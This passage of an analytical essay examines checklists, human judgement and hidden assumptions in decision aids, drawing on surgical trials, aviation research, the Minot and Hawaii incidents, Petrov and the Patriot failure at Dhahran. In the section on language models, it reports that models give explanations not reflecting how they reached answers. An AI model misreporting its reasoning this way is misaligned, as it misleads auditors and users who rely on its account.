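| 3 | 30.8% and 51.0% | 13.5% and 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% and 63.7% | 7.5% and 5.5% |
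| 5 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 21.4% and 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% and 18.1% | 10.1% and 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% and 92.1% | 12.4% and 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% and 51.7% | 6.1% and 3.6% |

The two largest falls in complications were at hospitals 1 and 5, where the share of patients who got all six steps did not change. If the list worked by getting staff to carry out these steps, the largest falls should have been at the hospitals that improved most on them.

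Better use of antibiotics probably explains the fall in complications at Hospital 5. The hospital gave antibiotics properly to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% after it. Infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which is enough to account for the whole fall in complications. Other research had already shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infection, so here the checklist got staff to do something effective that they had usually failed to do.

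Hospital 1 already carried out nearly every step on the checklist, yet its complications still fell by two-fifths. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, so the new briefings may have helped. The fall could also have come from the extra attention of being in a study, or partly from luck. Haynes and colleagues did not measure how often teams held the briefings, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

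### Trials and recent reviews

Randomised trials should give better evidence, but there are few of them and they have their own problems. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, describes a trial in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Specialties still waiting for it served as the comparison. Across 4,475 operations, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the change was not statistically significant.

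However, the researchers excluded 25.6% of the operations that should have used the list because the teams hadn't complied with it. If teams tended to skip the list in the most difficult cases, excluding those cases would make it look more effective than it was. But patients in the checklist group were also more likely to be having emergency surgery, which should have made their results worse. The trial is still the best evidence that the list can reduce complications in a rich country, though it is stronger evidence about the effect of using the list than about the effect of a hospital requiring it.

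In an Indian trial of 700 patients, also covered by the review of 25 studies, deaths, bleeding and wound problems fell but the total complication rate did not. The staff knew which patients were in which group and could have carried habits from one group to the other. AHRQ PSNet notes that several studies in the review found fewer deaths but no fewer complications, so it is hard to say how the checklist was working. Teams might have become better at rescuing patients after something went wrong, but small numbers of deaths also vary a good deal by chance.

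Newer work has not resolved the disagreement. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, again associates checklists with fewer complications and deaths, but the association doesn't show whether the checklist or the training and attention that came with it made the difference. *Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (2025) describes harm from surgery as "stubbornly high" after decades of effort, and raises the concern that hospitals put too much responsibility on individuals and do too little to change the systems those individuals work in. *Beyond compliance* (Habtie, Feleke and colleagues, 2025) recommends building the checklist into routine work and monitoring its use. A pilot trial listed as DecenTrialz's *Reducing deaths after surgery in low- and middle-income countries* planned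 to enrol 300 emergency patients between June 2025 and January 2026 to find out whether a much larger trial is feasible. The pilot is too small to measure an effect on deaths.

Taken together, the surgical studies make it likely that a checklist reduces harm when teams had often been skipping an important step and the list gets them to do it. They provide much weaker evidence that making a checklist compulsory will produce the same benefit.

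### Military checklists

There is far less evidence from military settings. McClernon, Finomore and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Digital Checklists for Command and Control Operations*, found almost no research on checklists in command centres. They studied the centre in Colorado Springs that serves both NORAD (the US-Canadian air-defence command) and US Northern Command. The centre directs military responses to national emergencies, and for 30 years its staff had used a paper binder of several hundred pages, with separate sections for emergencies in the air, on land and at sea. Operators held several places in the binder with their fingers while they directed other organisations. Whenever a procedure changed, someone had to print the new page and put it in the binder at every station.

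To find out whether a digital list would do better, the researchers recruited 21 Air Force Academy cadets with no experience of command centres, rather than the centre's staff. They gave each cadet a 16-item security checklist as either a paper document with tabbed pages, a digital document to scroll through, or a digital document with links to the relevant regulations. Cadets who had to scroll took longest and liked their version least. The paper and linked versions were about equally quick to use, and there was no significant difference in accuracy between the three.

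With about seven cadets in each group, the test could have missed a substantial difference in accuracy. The main complaint about the binder was having to hold several places at once, but the test list was too short to require this. McClernon and colleagues expected links to be more useful in the real centre, and they may be right, but they did not test this. They also did not compare any of the lists with having no list. The experiment gives a reason to avoid long scrolling documents, but it provides no evidence on whether the centre's checklists improve responses in an emergency.

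Armed forces have no outcome studies of their own, so they have to rely on evidence from aviation and surgery. A checklist is known to help only under fairly narrow conditions. The people who write it must know in advance which steps matter, and staff must sometimes be omitting those steps. The person answering must be able to see the true state of what is being checked and have enough time to look. Much of the preparation of a target folder meets these conditions. A missing aimpoint measurement resembles a missing dose of antibiotics, because staff know they need it and anyone who opens the folder can see that it is absent.

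Degani and Wiener's advice on wording also applies to military checklists. They wanted pilots to answer with the value they saw, such as the altimeter setting, because it is too easy to say "checked" without checking. An analyst can truthfully mark "imagery checked" beside a photograph that is five years old. If the line instead requires the date of the newest image, and someone other than the analyst reads it from the image itself, the photograph's age becomes obvious, though someone still has to decide whether it is too old to use.

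## Where a checklist cannot stand in for judgement

Even a well-worded checklist leaves open what a completed one proves. It is tempting to treat it as proof that the decision was sound, especially after something has gone wrong and an organisation wants to show that it took care. That inference needs three premises:

1. The ticks show that someone made the checks.
2. The checks cover what matters to the decision.
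3. A sound decision consists of such checks.

Better discipline can lead people to complete a checklist more honestly, but the checklist still can't cover a danger that its writers did not foresee or reduce a legal and moral judgement to a series of items.

### Ticks without checks

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing still carried nuclear warheads.

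Several people had a duty to notice that some of the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Air Force investigators found that the crew in the storage bunker did not inspect all the missiles and relied on an informal, outdated schedule. Staff at the control centre that tracked the weapons did not check its database, which had the right information. A navigator then looked only at the missiles under one wing, which happened to be unarmed, and signed for all 12 as unarmed. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale the next morning and stood there for about nine more hours before a crew noticed the warheads.

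The navigator signed for 12 missiles but inspected only six. Anyone who later read only the signed manifest would have found nothing wrong. Any one of the skipped checks would probably have stopped the flight, so Minot is not evidence that the procedure was badly designed. It does show that someone can sign for a check without completing it, even for nuclear weapons.

Earlier flights in the same programme had passed without incident, and repetition of that kind makes people less attentive. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a collection of research summaries by Feldman, Barshi and colleagues (2017), describes three pencil-and-paper experiments by Barshi and Healy that imitated a checklist. People proofreading sets of multiplication problems found significantly more errors when the order of the problems varied from set to set, or when alerts interrupted the routine, than when the order stayed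 the same. This is a difficulty for checklist designers, because a fixed order also helps a crew avoid leaving something out.

Airline crews skip checks too. Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed crews at three airlines and conclude in *Designing a Better Error Trap* that checklists and monitoring work less well than people generally assume. In 48 of the 194 checklist deviations they recorded, crews did not correctly follow the usual sequence of setting the controls from memory and then verifying them with the list. In some of these, one or both pilots skipped all or part of the first step, so the list became the only check of some controls instead of the second.

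People can also tick an item because they wrongly believe they have completed it. AeroSafety World (2008), an aviation safety magazine, explains that pilots are cued to start each item by the impression that they have finished the previous one, and that interruptions can create false memories. So although a missing tick is good evidence that someone missed a step, a tick is weaker evidence that someone did it.

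### Following the wrong list correctly

A crew can make every check honestly and still be using the wrong list. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, compared what the designers of non-normal checklists expect with what happens in the cockpit. Burian interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, watched a similar number of pilots in simulators and analysed lists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines. Burian concluded that there is no such thing as a perfect checklist.

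Checklist designers expect crews to diagnose the fault correctly and then pick the matching list. In simulators, crews often see a low oil pressure alert and turn to the list for that alert, even though the pressure is low because the engine has stopped. They can complete every item on that list without dealing with the engine failure.

For *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au showed Boeing 737 pilots at an airline's crew base a poster of the flight deck, described five faults and asked each pilot what they would do. The 15 pilots whose answers counted made 23 errors in selecting a checklist, and Au attributed 20 of these to fixating on a single prominent cue.

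In one scenario, an engine showed no oil pressure during start-up on the ground. Four pilots chose the low oil pressure checklist. Two of them realised their mistake when it led to steps for an engine failure in flight, such as preparing to land on one engine. Another kept reading aloud and passed over the irrelevant lines until reaching the one that shut the engine down. All four had the same text, and the two who recovered did so by asking whether its instructions made sense.

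Designers can print a description of the fault under the checklist's title. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) calls this a condition statement, and pilots use it to confirm that they have the right list. Burian's earlier paper also recommends telling crews which further signs to look for before they commit themselves. Both measures help crews diagnose the fault more carefully, but crews still have to use their own judgement to diagnose it.

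Sometimes no checklist fits the situation. In March 2000, the captain's and first officer's instruments on a 737 showed different speeds and altitudes just after take-off, and the captain could find no checklist that applied. They returned safely in good weather. Even when a checklist applies, the crew may not have time to complete it. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists used on Swissair Flight 111 in 1998 could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete. The aircraft hit the sea about 20 minutes after the crew first noticed an odd smell.

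A false missile alert in Hawaii involved both a wrong diagnosis and a missing procedure. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across the state displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and the words "this is not a drill". The US Federal Communications Commission traced the alert to an unannounced drill at the state's emergency management agency. A supervisor had played a recorded message that began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times. But the message also included the line "this is not a drill", taken from the script for a real attack.

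Other officers in the room understood that it was a drill. The officer who sent the alert wrote that they had missed the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real. The officer then followed the procedure for a real attack. The software required confirmation, which catches people who click the wrong button, but this officer meant to send the alert and confirmed it.

The correction took 38 minutes, partly because the agency had no prepared message and no procedure for withdrawing a false warning. The officer's reliability also mattered, because the state's inquiry reported that the same person had mistaken drills for real events before. But the agency had designed a process that allowed one person to send the alert on a mistaken belief.

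### Two checks that share a source

Hawaii's agency responded by requiring two people to approve an alert. A second check adds less protection when its errors have the same cause as those of the first.

Suppose two reviewers examine target records and each misses 5% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of the errors (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Out of 10,000 errors, the first reviewer misses 500 and the second catches 475 of those, so 25 get through.

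Now suppose that both reviewers compare each record with the same database, and that the 5% they miss are the cases in which the database is wrong. The second reviewer passes the same 500 errors as the first, so the combined miss rate is still 5%. That is 20 times as many errors as independent reviewers would miss, although the paperwork in both cases would show two completed reviews.

Most real pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. In the table, each reviewer's miss rate stays at 5%, and only the share due to errors that the shared database hides from both reviewers changes. Their other misses are assumed to be independent.

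| Errors hidden from both by the shared database | Errors that both miss | Number missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 25 |
| 1% | 1.16% | 116 |
| 2.5% | 2.56% | 256 |
| 5% | 5% | 500 |

Even if the database accounts for only a fifth of each reviewer's misses, more than four times as many errors get through as with independent checks. Adding reviewers who use the same database hardly helps. A third independent check would reduce the 25 errors to about one, but a third reviewer using the faulty database would leave all 500.

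Checks can depend on one another even when the people doing them don't share a database. If each crew at Minot assumed that the previous one had inspected the missiles, then once one crew skipped the inspection, the later crews skipped it too. A commander should ask what each signer looked at before treating five signatures as five independent checks.

### A checklist that misled its users

When a warning system opens a checklist automatically, the checklist and the warning come from the same source. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how this affects a crew's decisions. A few years later, Mosier helped coin the term "automation bias".

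One study compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a traditional paper one in a flight simulation that involved shutting down an engine. With one electronic version, the crew had to acknowledge each item, while the other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked items as complete by itself. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appear to be the same simulator flights, in which 12 crews from a major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs.

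Mosier describes an emergency in *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids*. A twin-engined aircraft takes off from San Francisco after a warning about birds near the end of the runway. As it climbs, the fire light for the left engine comes on briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and the electronic checklist for a left-engine fire opens automatically, with instructions to shut that engine down. The left engine's gauges worsen briefly and then recover. The right engine's gauges show it failing fast, but no message or checklist appears for it.

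Shutting down the left engine would leave the aircraft with only its more badly damaged engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same percentages for an unnamed study and specifies that the 75% figure applies to crews whose checklists sensed the aircraft's state.

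Jovchevski and colleagues describe the left engine as the one that was not on fire, but the evidence in Mosier's scenario was less clear. The left engine had shown real signs of trouble, and pilots learn to take a fire warning seriously. The checklist was a reasonable response to a fire in one engine when the other was healthy, but it did not display that condition. The right engine was no longer healthy, and a crew could discover this only by looking at its gauges.

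The percentages probably rest on very few crews. If the 12 crews were split evenly between the three kinds of checklist, three of the four crews with the self-marking electronic list made the mistake, compared with one of the four with paper. If the type of list made no difference and four of those eight crews would have shut down the engine anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the electronic group about 24% of the time. The result is a useful warning, but it can't support a claim that electronic checklists triple the error rate.

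Mosier and colleagues warned that a checklist becomes dangerous when crews rely on its account of the aircraft's state and stop looking at the aircraft's own systems. A pilot with a paper list has to look at the displays to find out whether a step has worked, and may notice while doing so that the other engine is failing. If the list ticks off steps automatically, the pilot has less reason to look. The researchers also compared crews working from memory with crews reading the list, and concluded that requiring steps from memory can discourage information gathering too. In both cases the procedure becomes more automatic, so the crew has fewer chances to question the diagnosis.

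Here, a safeguard caused the automation bias. The checklist should have slowed the crew down, but a crew that accepted the fire message could treat the checklist as confirmation of it, even though the message itself had opened the checklist.

Paper lists are dangerous in other ways. In 1980, the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines Flight 163 spent several minutes looking for the cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. Burian counts automatic display as a distinct advantage of electronic lists for this reason. Boorman (2001) writes that the designers of the Boeing 777's electronic checklist mainly wanted to prevent the errors crews make with paper, and aimed to introduce no new kinds of error, but this doesn't prove that they succeeded. Still, when an alert is right, automatically opening the matching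 list saves time that a crew may badly need. The automatic list does harm in the rarer cases where the alert points to the wrong problem, which is also when the crew most needs to look elsewhere.

### Proportionality

A checklist could in principle contain every relevant fact, and independent people could check each one accurately, yet the decision could still be open. The clearest case is proportionality, the legal rule against excessive civilian harm. Suppose a staff expects a strike on a fuel depot to kill four people in a neighbouring house. A checklist can confirm that a certified estimator produced that number, that planners considered a smaller weapon and a different hour, that a lawyer reviewed the plan, and that someone wrote down the expected advantage, but these checks don't settle whether the expected harm is excessive.

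All of those lines could be true of either a lawful or an unlawful strike. Whether four deaths are excessive depends on what losing the fuel would do to the enemy's operations that week. Lives and fuel have no common unit, so somebody has to weigh them against each other.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths would not settle the question. If the limit were ten, it would permit nine deaths for a depot that the enemy had almost stopped using, and forbid 11 for an attack that would save hundreds of people. US procedure instead uses thresholds to send the harder cases to more senior people. A staff could score each target with a formula, but then the judgement would be made by whoever chose the weights, perhaps months earlier and without knowing about the house or the depot.

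Defenders of formulas could object that two commanders with the same folder may reach opposite conclusions, and that people should not live or die according to which commander is on duty. Checklists meet part of this serious objection, because they make both commanders consider the same facts and record reasons that others can examine later. But they can't make both commanders weigh those facts correctly. Consistent decisions can also be wrong, as they would be if everyone on a staff applied the same bad formula.

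### The case for procedure

None of this shows that people decide better without procedures. Unaided judgement varies a great deal, even among professionals with the same information. When Au described a surging, overheating engine to 15 airline pilots, six first turned to the checklist for engine failure, five to the one for fire, three to the one for overheating, and only one to the correct checklist. Procedures can't remove this variation in diagnosis, but they can remove much of the variation in the steps that follow.

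Memory is also unreliable, so people who skip a written procedure to save time may take longer overall. Au cites an earlier study of emergency descents, which pilots make when an aircraft loses cabin pressure. Crews who read the checklist took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner. Crews who worked from memory sometimes forgot to deploy the speedbrakes, the panels that help an aircraft descend faster.

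Improvisation often rests on a mistaken idea of how the machine works. When Au gave pilots a scenario in which both engines fail in heavy rain, they added many steps of their own. Some were prepared to let the engines overheat during a restart, which could have ruined engines that had only stopped temporarily. Two would have waited three seconds between restart attempts so that excess fuel could clear, a habit from their military flying that Au calls a folk belief.

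Similar mistakes have happened in flight. In 1996, the flight engineer of a Boeing 727 dealt with an air-conditioning fault without consulting the checklist, and opened a valve that should have been closed according to the checklist. The aircraft lost pressure, and the captain and two others on the flight deck briefly lost consciousness. In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 completed the checklists for a fault in the tail's controls and then kept troubleshooting. Burian reports that the further troubleshooting seems to have made the aircraft harder to control before it crashed into the Pacific.

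People who break rules may be poor judges of when to do so. Feldman and colleagues summarise a doctoral thesis by Lindvall, who found that airline pilots who chose to violate a procedure had less rational and more spontaneous decision-making styles than those who complied. Overconfidence in their own non-technical skills was also related to violations. These are associations, so they don't show that every violation was unwise. But they count against letting individuals decide when the rules apply, because the people most willing to break the rules may be the most overconfident.

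Berman and Dismukes add that a pilot who deviates from a procedure may unknowingly give up a margin of safety. Similarly, an airman who has moved dozens of harmless missiles has never seen the serial-number check find anything, and its value becomes apparent only when a missile is armed.

Accident reports exaggerate the case against improvising, because improvisations that work rarely lead to a report. One of Au's pilots would have countered a runaway stabiliser, a moving part of the tail, with a step that was not on the checklist. That step had worked when the pilot once had the same fault in flight. And the pilots who abandoned the low oil pressure checklist were right to do so. The evidence shows that people who depart from procedure are often wrong, but it can't show that they usually are.

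In a case study of an oil and gas company (also summarised by Feldman and colleagues), Antonsen, Skarholt and Ringstad argue that standardisation makes normal work more predictable but is by definition a strategy for known hazards. They warn that too much of it could weaken an organisation's ability to handle a crisis. An officer in an emergency may not know whether the procedure was written with that situation in mind, and deciding this also takes judgement.

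### Petrov's false alarm

Advocates of discretion often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile launches.

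Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service, and that ground radars showed nothing. These were good reasons, but the last was weaker because ground radars could not yet have detected missiles that were still below the horizon. Petrov was never certain, and he did not have the authority to launch anything. A report of an attack would have gone to leaders who might also have doubted it.

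Petrov deserves credit for deciding correctly under terrible pressure. But one correct decision is little evidence of whether officers in general should have the discretion to dismiss a warning. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of officer. One judges both real and false alarms correctly 90% of the time, one tosses a coin, and one dismisses every alarm. Now suppose an officer chosen at random correctly identifies a false alarm.

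| Kind of officer | Correct on a false alarm | Correct on a real attack | Probability after one false alarm called correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 90% | 90% | 38% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| Dismisses every alarm | 100% | 0% | 42% |

The outcome is slightly stronger evidence that Petrov never believed warnings than that he had good judgement. His stated reasons make the first unlikely, but the outcome alone can't show which kind of officer he was. Only a real attack could, and there has never been one.

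The story is also famous because it ended well. A fair test of discretion would include every case in which someone weighed a system's output against their own judgement, including the Vincennes, where officers trusted a colleague's report that the aircraft was descending, even though their consoles contradicted it. Nobody has a complete list of such cases, especially from nuclear forces, which keep most of their false alarms secret.

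Much of what Petrov did could be written into a procedure. A rule against reporting an attack until a different kind of sensor confirmed it would have led to the right answer that night, whoever was on duty. But in a real attack, missiles from the United States would have arrived in about half an hour, and waiting for the radars to confirm them would have used up much of that time.

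## Assumptions built into decision aids, and why they are hard to audit

The high reliability rating on Petrov's false alarm was valid only if nothing except a rocket flame could look like one to the satellites. An embedded assumption is a condition like this one, which must hold for an aid's output to be valid but which the output does not display. When the assumption fails, every part of the aid may still work as its engineers intended, in which case a search for broken parts finds nothing.

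Every decision aid rests on many assumptions, and most never cause trouble. The ones worth looking for are those that can become false while the aid is in use.

### Five kinds of embedded assumption

Many aids are designed as if their data were current. An aid that ranks buildings using the US target database, which contains stale entries, may rank a building the same whether an analyst confirmed its record last week or nobody has checked it for ten years. The older record may have been correct when an analyst entered it, but the building may have changed hands since.

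Designers also assume that users will understand a label as they do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a guide for commanders who use AI-based aids, compares two ways of presenting one forecast. A display could show a 90% chance of an uprising, or it could show that unrest followed within a set number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators. The longer version prompts a reader to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The Patriot's "anti-radiation missile" label had a similar problem in 2003, since it meant that an object fitted a very broad description of such missiles.

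A third assumption is that the setting resembles the one in which engineers tested the aid. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the problem with overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany. A model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in the other two, where the landscape looks different. They did not present this as a measured result, but models have failed in practice when conditions changed. Those that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

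The threshold for raising an alert depends on how common threats are and how much worse one mistake is than the other. An aid should raise an alert when its evidence is stronger than this figure:

harmless objects per threat × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss)

A decision aid should issue an alert only when the evidence is some number of times more likely to come from a threat than from something harmless. That threshold depends on how common threats are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If threats and harmless aircraft are equally common and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1, so any evidence that favours a threat justifies an alert. With 4,500 harmless aircraft for each threat, roughly the ratio over Iraq in 2003, the threshold is 4,500. Treating a miss as ten times worse than a false alarm lowers it only to 450. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced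 by military AI applications* explains that the Army sent its Patriots to that war expecting heavy missile attacks. A threshold suited to such attacks could be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands for the air traffic the crews actually faced, even if the radar was working properly.

Finally, designers assume that people will use the aid as expected. Probasco and colleagues worry about language-model products that their makers present as an all-purpose "battle buddy". An operator who can type any request will sooner or later ask for something that nobody tested. The best-documented failure of this kind is much older and involved leaving a computer switched on.

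### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there was running but never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

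When a Patriot radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object should appear next. It then processed signals only from a small region, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could fire. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

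The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, as one third is in decimal. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest. The mathematics is simple enough to follow by hand. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored number was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million:

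- Error in each tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = about 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = about 0.343 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's table gives the shift at several running times, and its last column extends the Army's figures for 8 and 20 hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
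|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, about five times the limit. The distances in metres imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO's text gives a lower speed, 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the missile would have been far outside the gate.

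The rounding error should have been harmless, though. Skeel points out that tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, not the time of day. If both times are short by one part in a million, so is the interval. For pulses one second apart, the error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

An improvement to the Patriot's software made its clock error dangerous. When the Army sent the Patriot to the Gulf, programmers modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles and added a more accurate way of converting clock time. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The old code had relied on both times in a subtraction being wrong by the same proportion. The computer now subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the whole accumulated error stayed in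 the answer. Someone who reviewed the new conversion on its own would have correctly found that it was better than the old one.

The assumption about running time came from the Patriot's original design. Engineers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and expected it to run for a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries stayed in fixed positions and kept guard around the clock.

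On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long. They released a software correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. They did not give a number of hours, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery until it stopped tracking. They could have estimated a limit from the Israeli data, since a 20% shift after eight hours implied a 50% shift after 20. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

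Ding's explanation, the gap between contractors and users, seems right about the run-time assumption. It explains less about the conversion that programmers put in some places and not others, which was a mistake in the software itself. The clock error explains why the battery did not try to intercept the Scud, but a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

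Watching the console more closely would probably not have helped the crew, because the system filtered out signals outside the gate. Their failure to fire was an omission error, but it would be unfair to call it automation bias. The useful evidence was the number of hours since the last restart, and nobody had told them that it mattered.

### Why audits miss them

The confidence score that an auditor might check first usually reflects how well the input matches a rule or a learned pattern. It doesn't fall as the input gets older unless a designer makes it do so. Suppose that 99% of the building labels in a database are correct when analysts enter them, and that 2% of the buildings change use each year. About 89% of the labels are still correct after five years and about 81% after ten, but an aid that reads them may display 99% throughout. Showing the date when someone last checked the building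 would help. The date of the record's last edit may only show when someone corrected a spelling.

Staffs seldom learn after a strike whether the aid was right about the target, so they can't audit it simply by counting its mistakes. Even with good feedback, they would need many cases to show that errors are rare. Suppose investigators established the truth about 60 targets chosen at random and found that the aid had been right every time. An aid that errs once in 20 cases would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 confirmed cases without a mistake. The targets that investigators can reach are also unlikely to be a random sample.

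Auditors may also be unable to inspect how an aid works. Probasco and colleagues reviewed military aids on sale or in development in several countries and acknowledged that they did not know exactly how each one worked. Governments classify some of these systems, and vendors may own the software and the data behind it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the current US rules for testing military AI before and after it enters service. Programme managers must make sure that testers get the training data and technical specifications, and test organisations help to write access to the developer's models and methods into contracts. This is sensible, but it makes access depend on terms negotiated before the purchase.

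An approval covers one version of the software in one set of conditions. Programmers changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and each installation took a battery out of service for an hour or two. A commander under missile attack has good reason to want quick changes and short shutdowns, which leaves little time to retest everything a change might affect. An assumption can also fail without any change to the software, as the run-time assumption did once the batteries stopped moving.

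Tests mostly cover conditions that somebody has already thought of. The Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot after Dhahran, when everyone knew that running time mattered. To address this problem, the 2024 manual requires a separate set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike those the model learned from. But the same passage directs testers to base that set on existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning. If the planners and the designers share assumptions about the next war, the hidden test data will reflect them too, and a system can pass because of those shared assumptions even though its developers never saw the data.

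### What learned models and language models change

GAO's auditors could trace the Dhahran failure to particular machine instructions because people had written them. A learned model instead gets its rules from patterns in its training data. If every barracks in the training images had a parade ground, the model may have learned to identify barracks by their parade grounds, but an auditor will find no line of code that mentions them. The Department of Defense manual warns that training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. A version retrained on that data may therefore contain different assumptions from the one testers approved.

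The scarcity of military data makes the assumptions in decision aids harder to audit. Weather forecasters have vast numbers of measurements of what they predict. For uprisings, according to Probasco and colleagues, there are hundreds of examples at most, and enemies hide their rarest and most valuable equipment. Developers can fill gaps with simulated data, but simulations have their own assumptions. These are much easier to test for a missile's flight, which follows known physics, than for the behavior of a crowd or a government. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found that few tactical or operational models outside physics had ever been adequately validated.

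The usual measures of success may not reveal the problem either. CNAS (2025), a US defence think tank, cautions that technical measures of a model's performance may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* argues that developers support claims about military AI with evaluations that are too narrow or have little relevance to safety. The institute is right that a high score on a general benchmark proves little about a targeting task, which is a reason to test the targeting task itself. But a narrow evaluation is fine if the permitted use is equally narrow.

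It is hard to restrict a language model to narrow uses, because the same chat window accepts a request to summarise a report and a request to propose a plan of attack. Models can also make up reasons for their answers. Probasco and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers, and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. An auditor who asks a model what it assumed will therefore get a plausible list that may have little to do with the answer, though the list can still be useful as suggestions for a person to check. The REASON programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, aims to build software that challenges analysts' conclusions and improves their arguments. This is a better use of the technology than asking a model to explain its own answers.

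The 2024 US testing manual mainly covers models trained on labelled examples. It does not yet cover generative AI, which includes language models, and expressly excludes it until testers have mature procedures for it. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy memorandum titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Some work on testing procedures is under way. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a project to write and test rules for staff at NORAD and US Northern Command who use language models to summarise documents. The project aims to save time without losing accuracy. Summaries are a good place to start because a person can check them against the originals, although checking takes up some of the time saved.

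### Registers and assumption checks

The easiest method is an assumption register, a list of the conditions an aid depends on, with the evidence for each and a sign that it no longer holds. A useful entry for the Patriot would have been "the crew restarts the computer at least every 20 hours". The 2024 manual requires something similar, model cards and data cards, which are short documents that describe a model's purpose, test performance, data sources and limits.

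There is little direct evidence that registers of assumptions prevent accidents. The Army's message of 21 February was in effect a register entry, and it failed because it contained no number and required no action. An entry works only if someone on duty can tell when the assumption no longer holds. A register also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, such as the old code's reliance on two matching errors.

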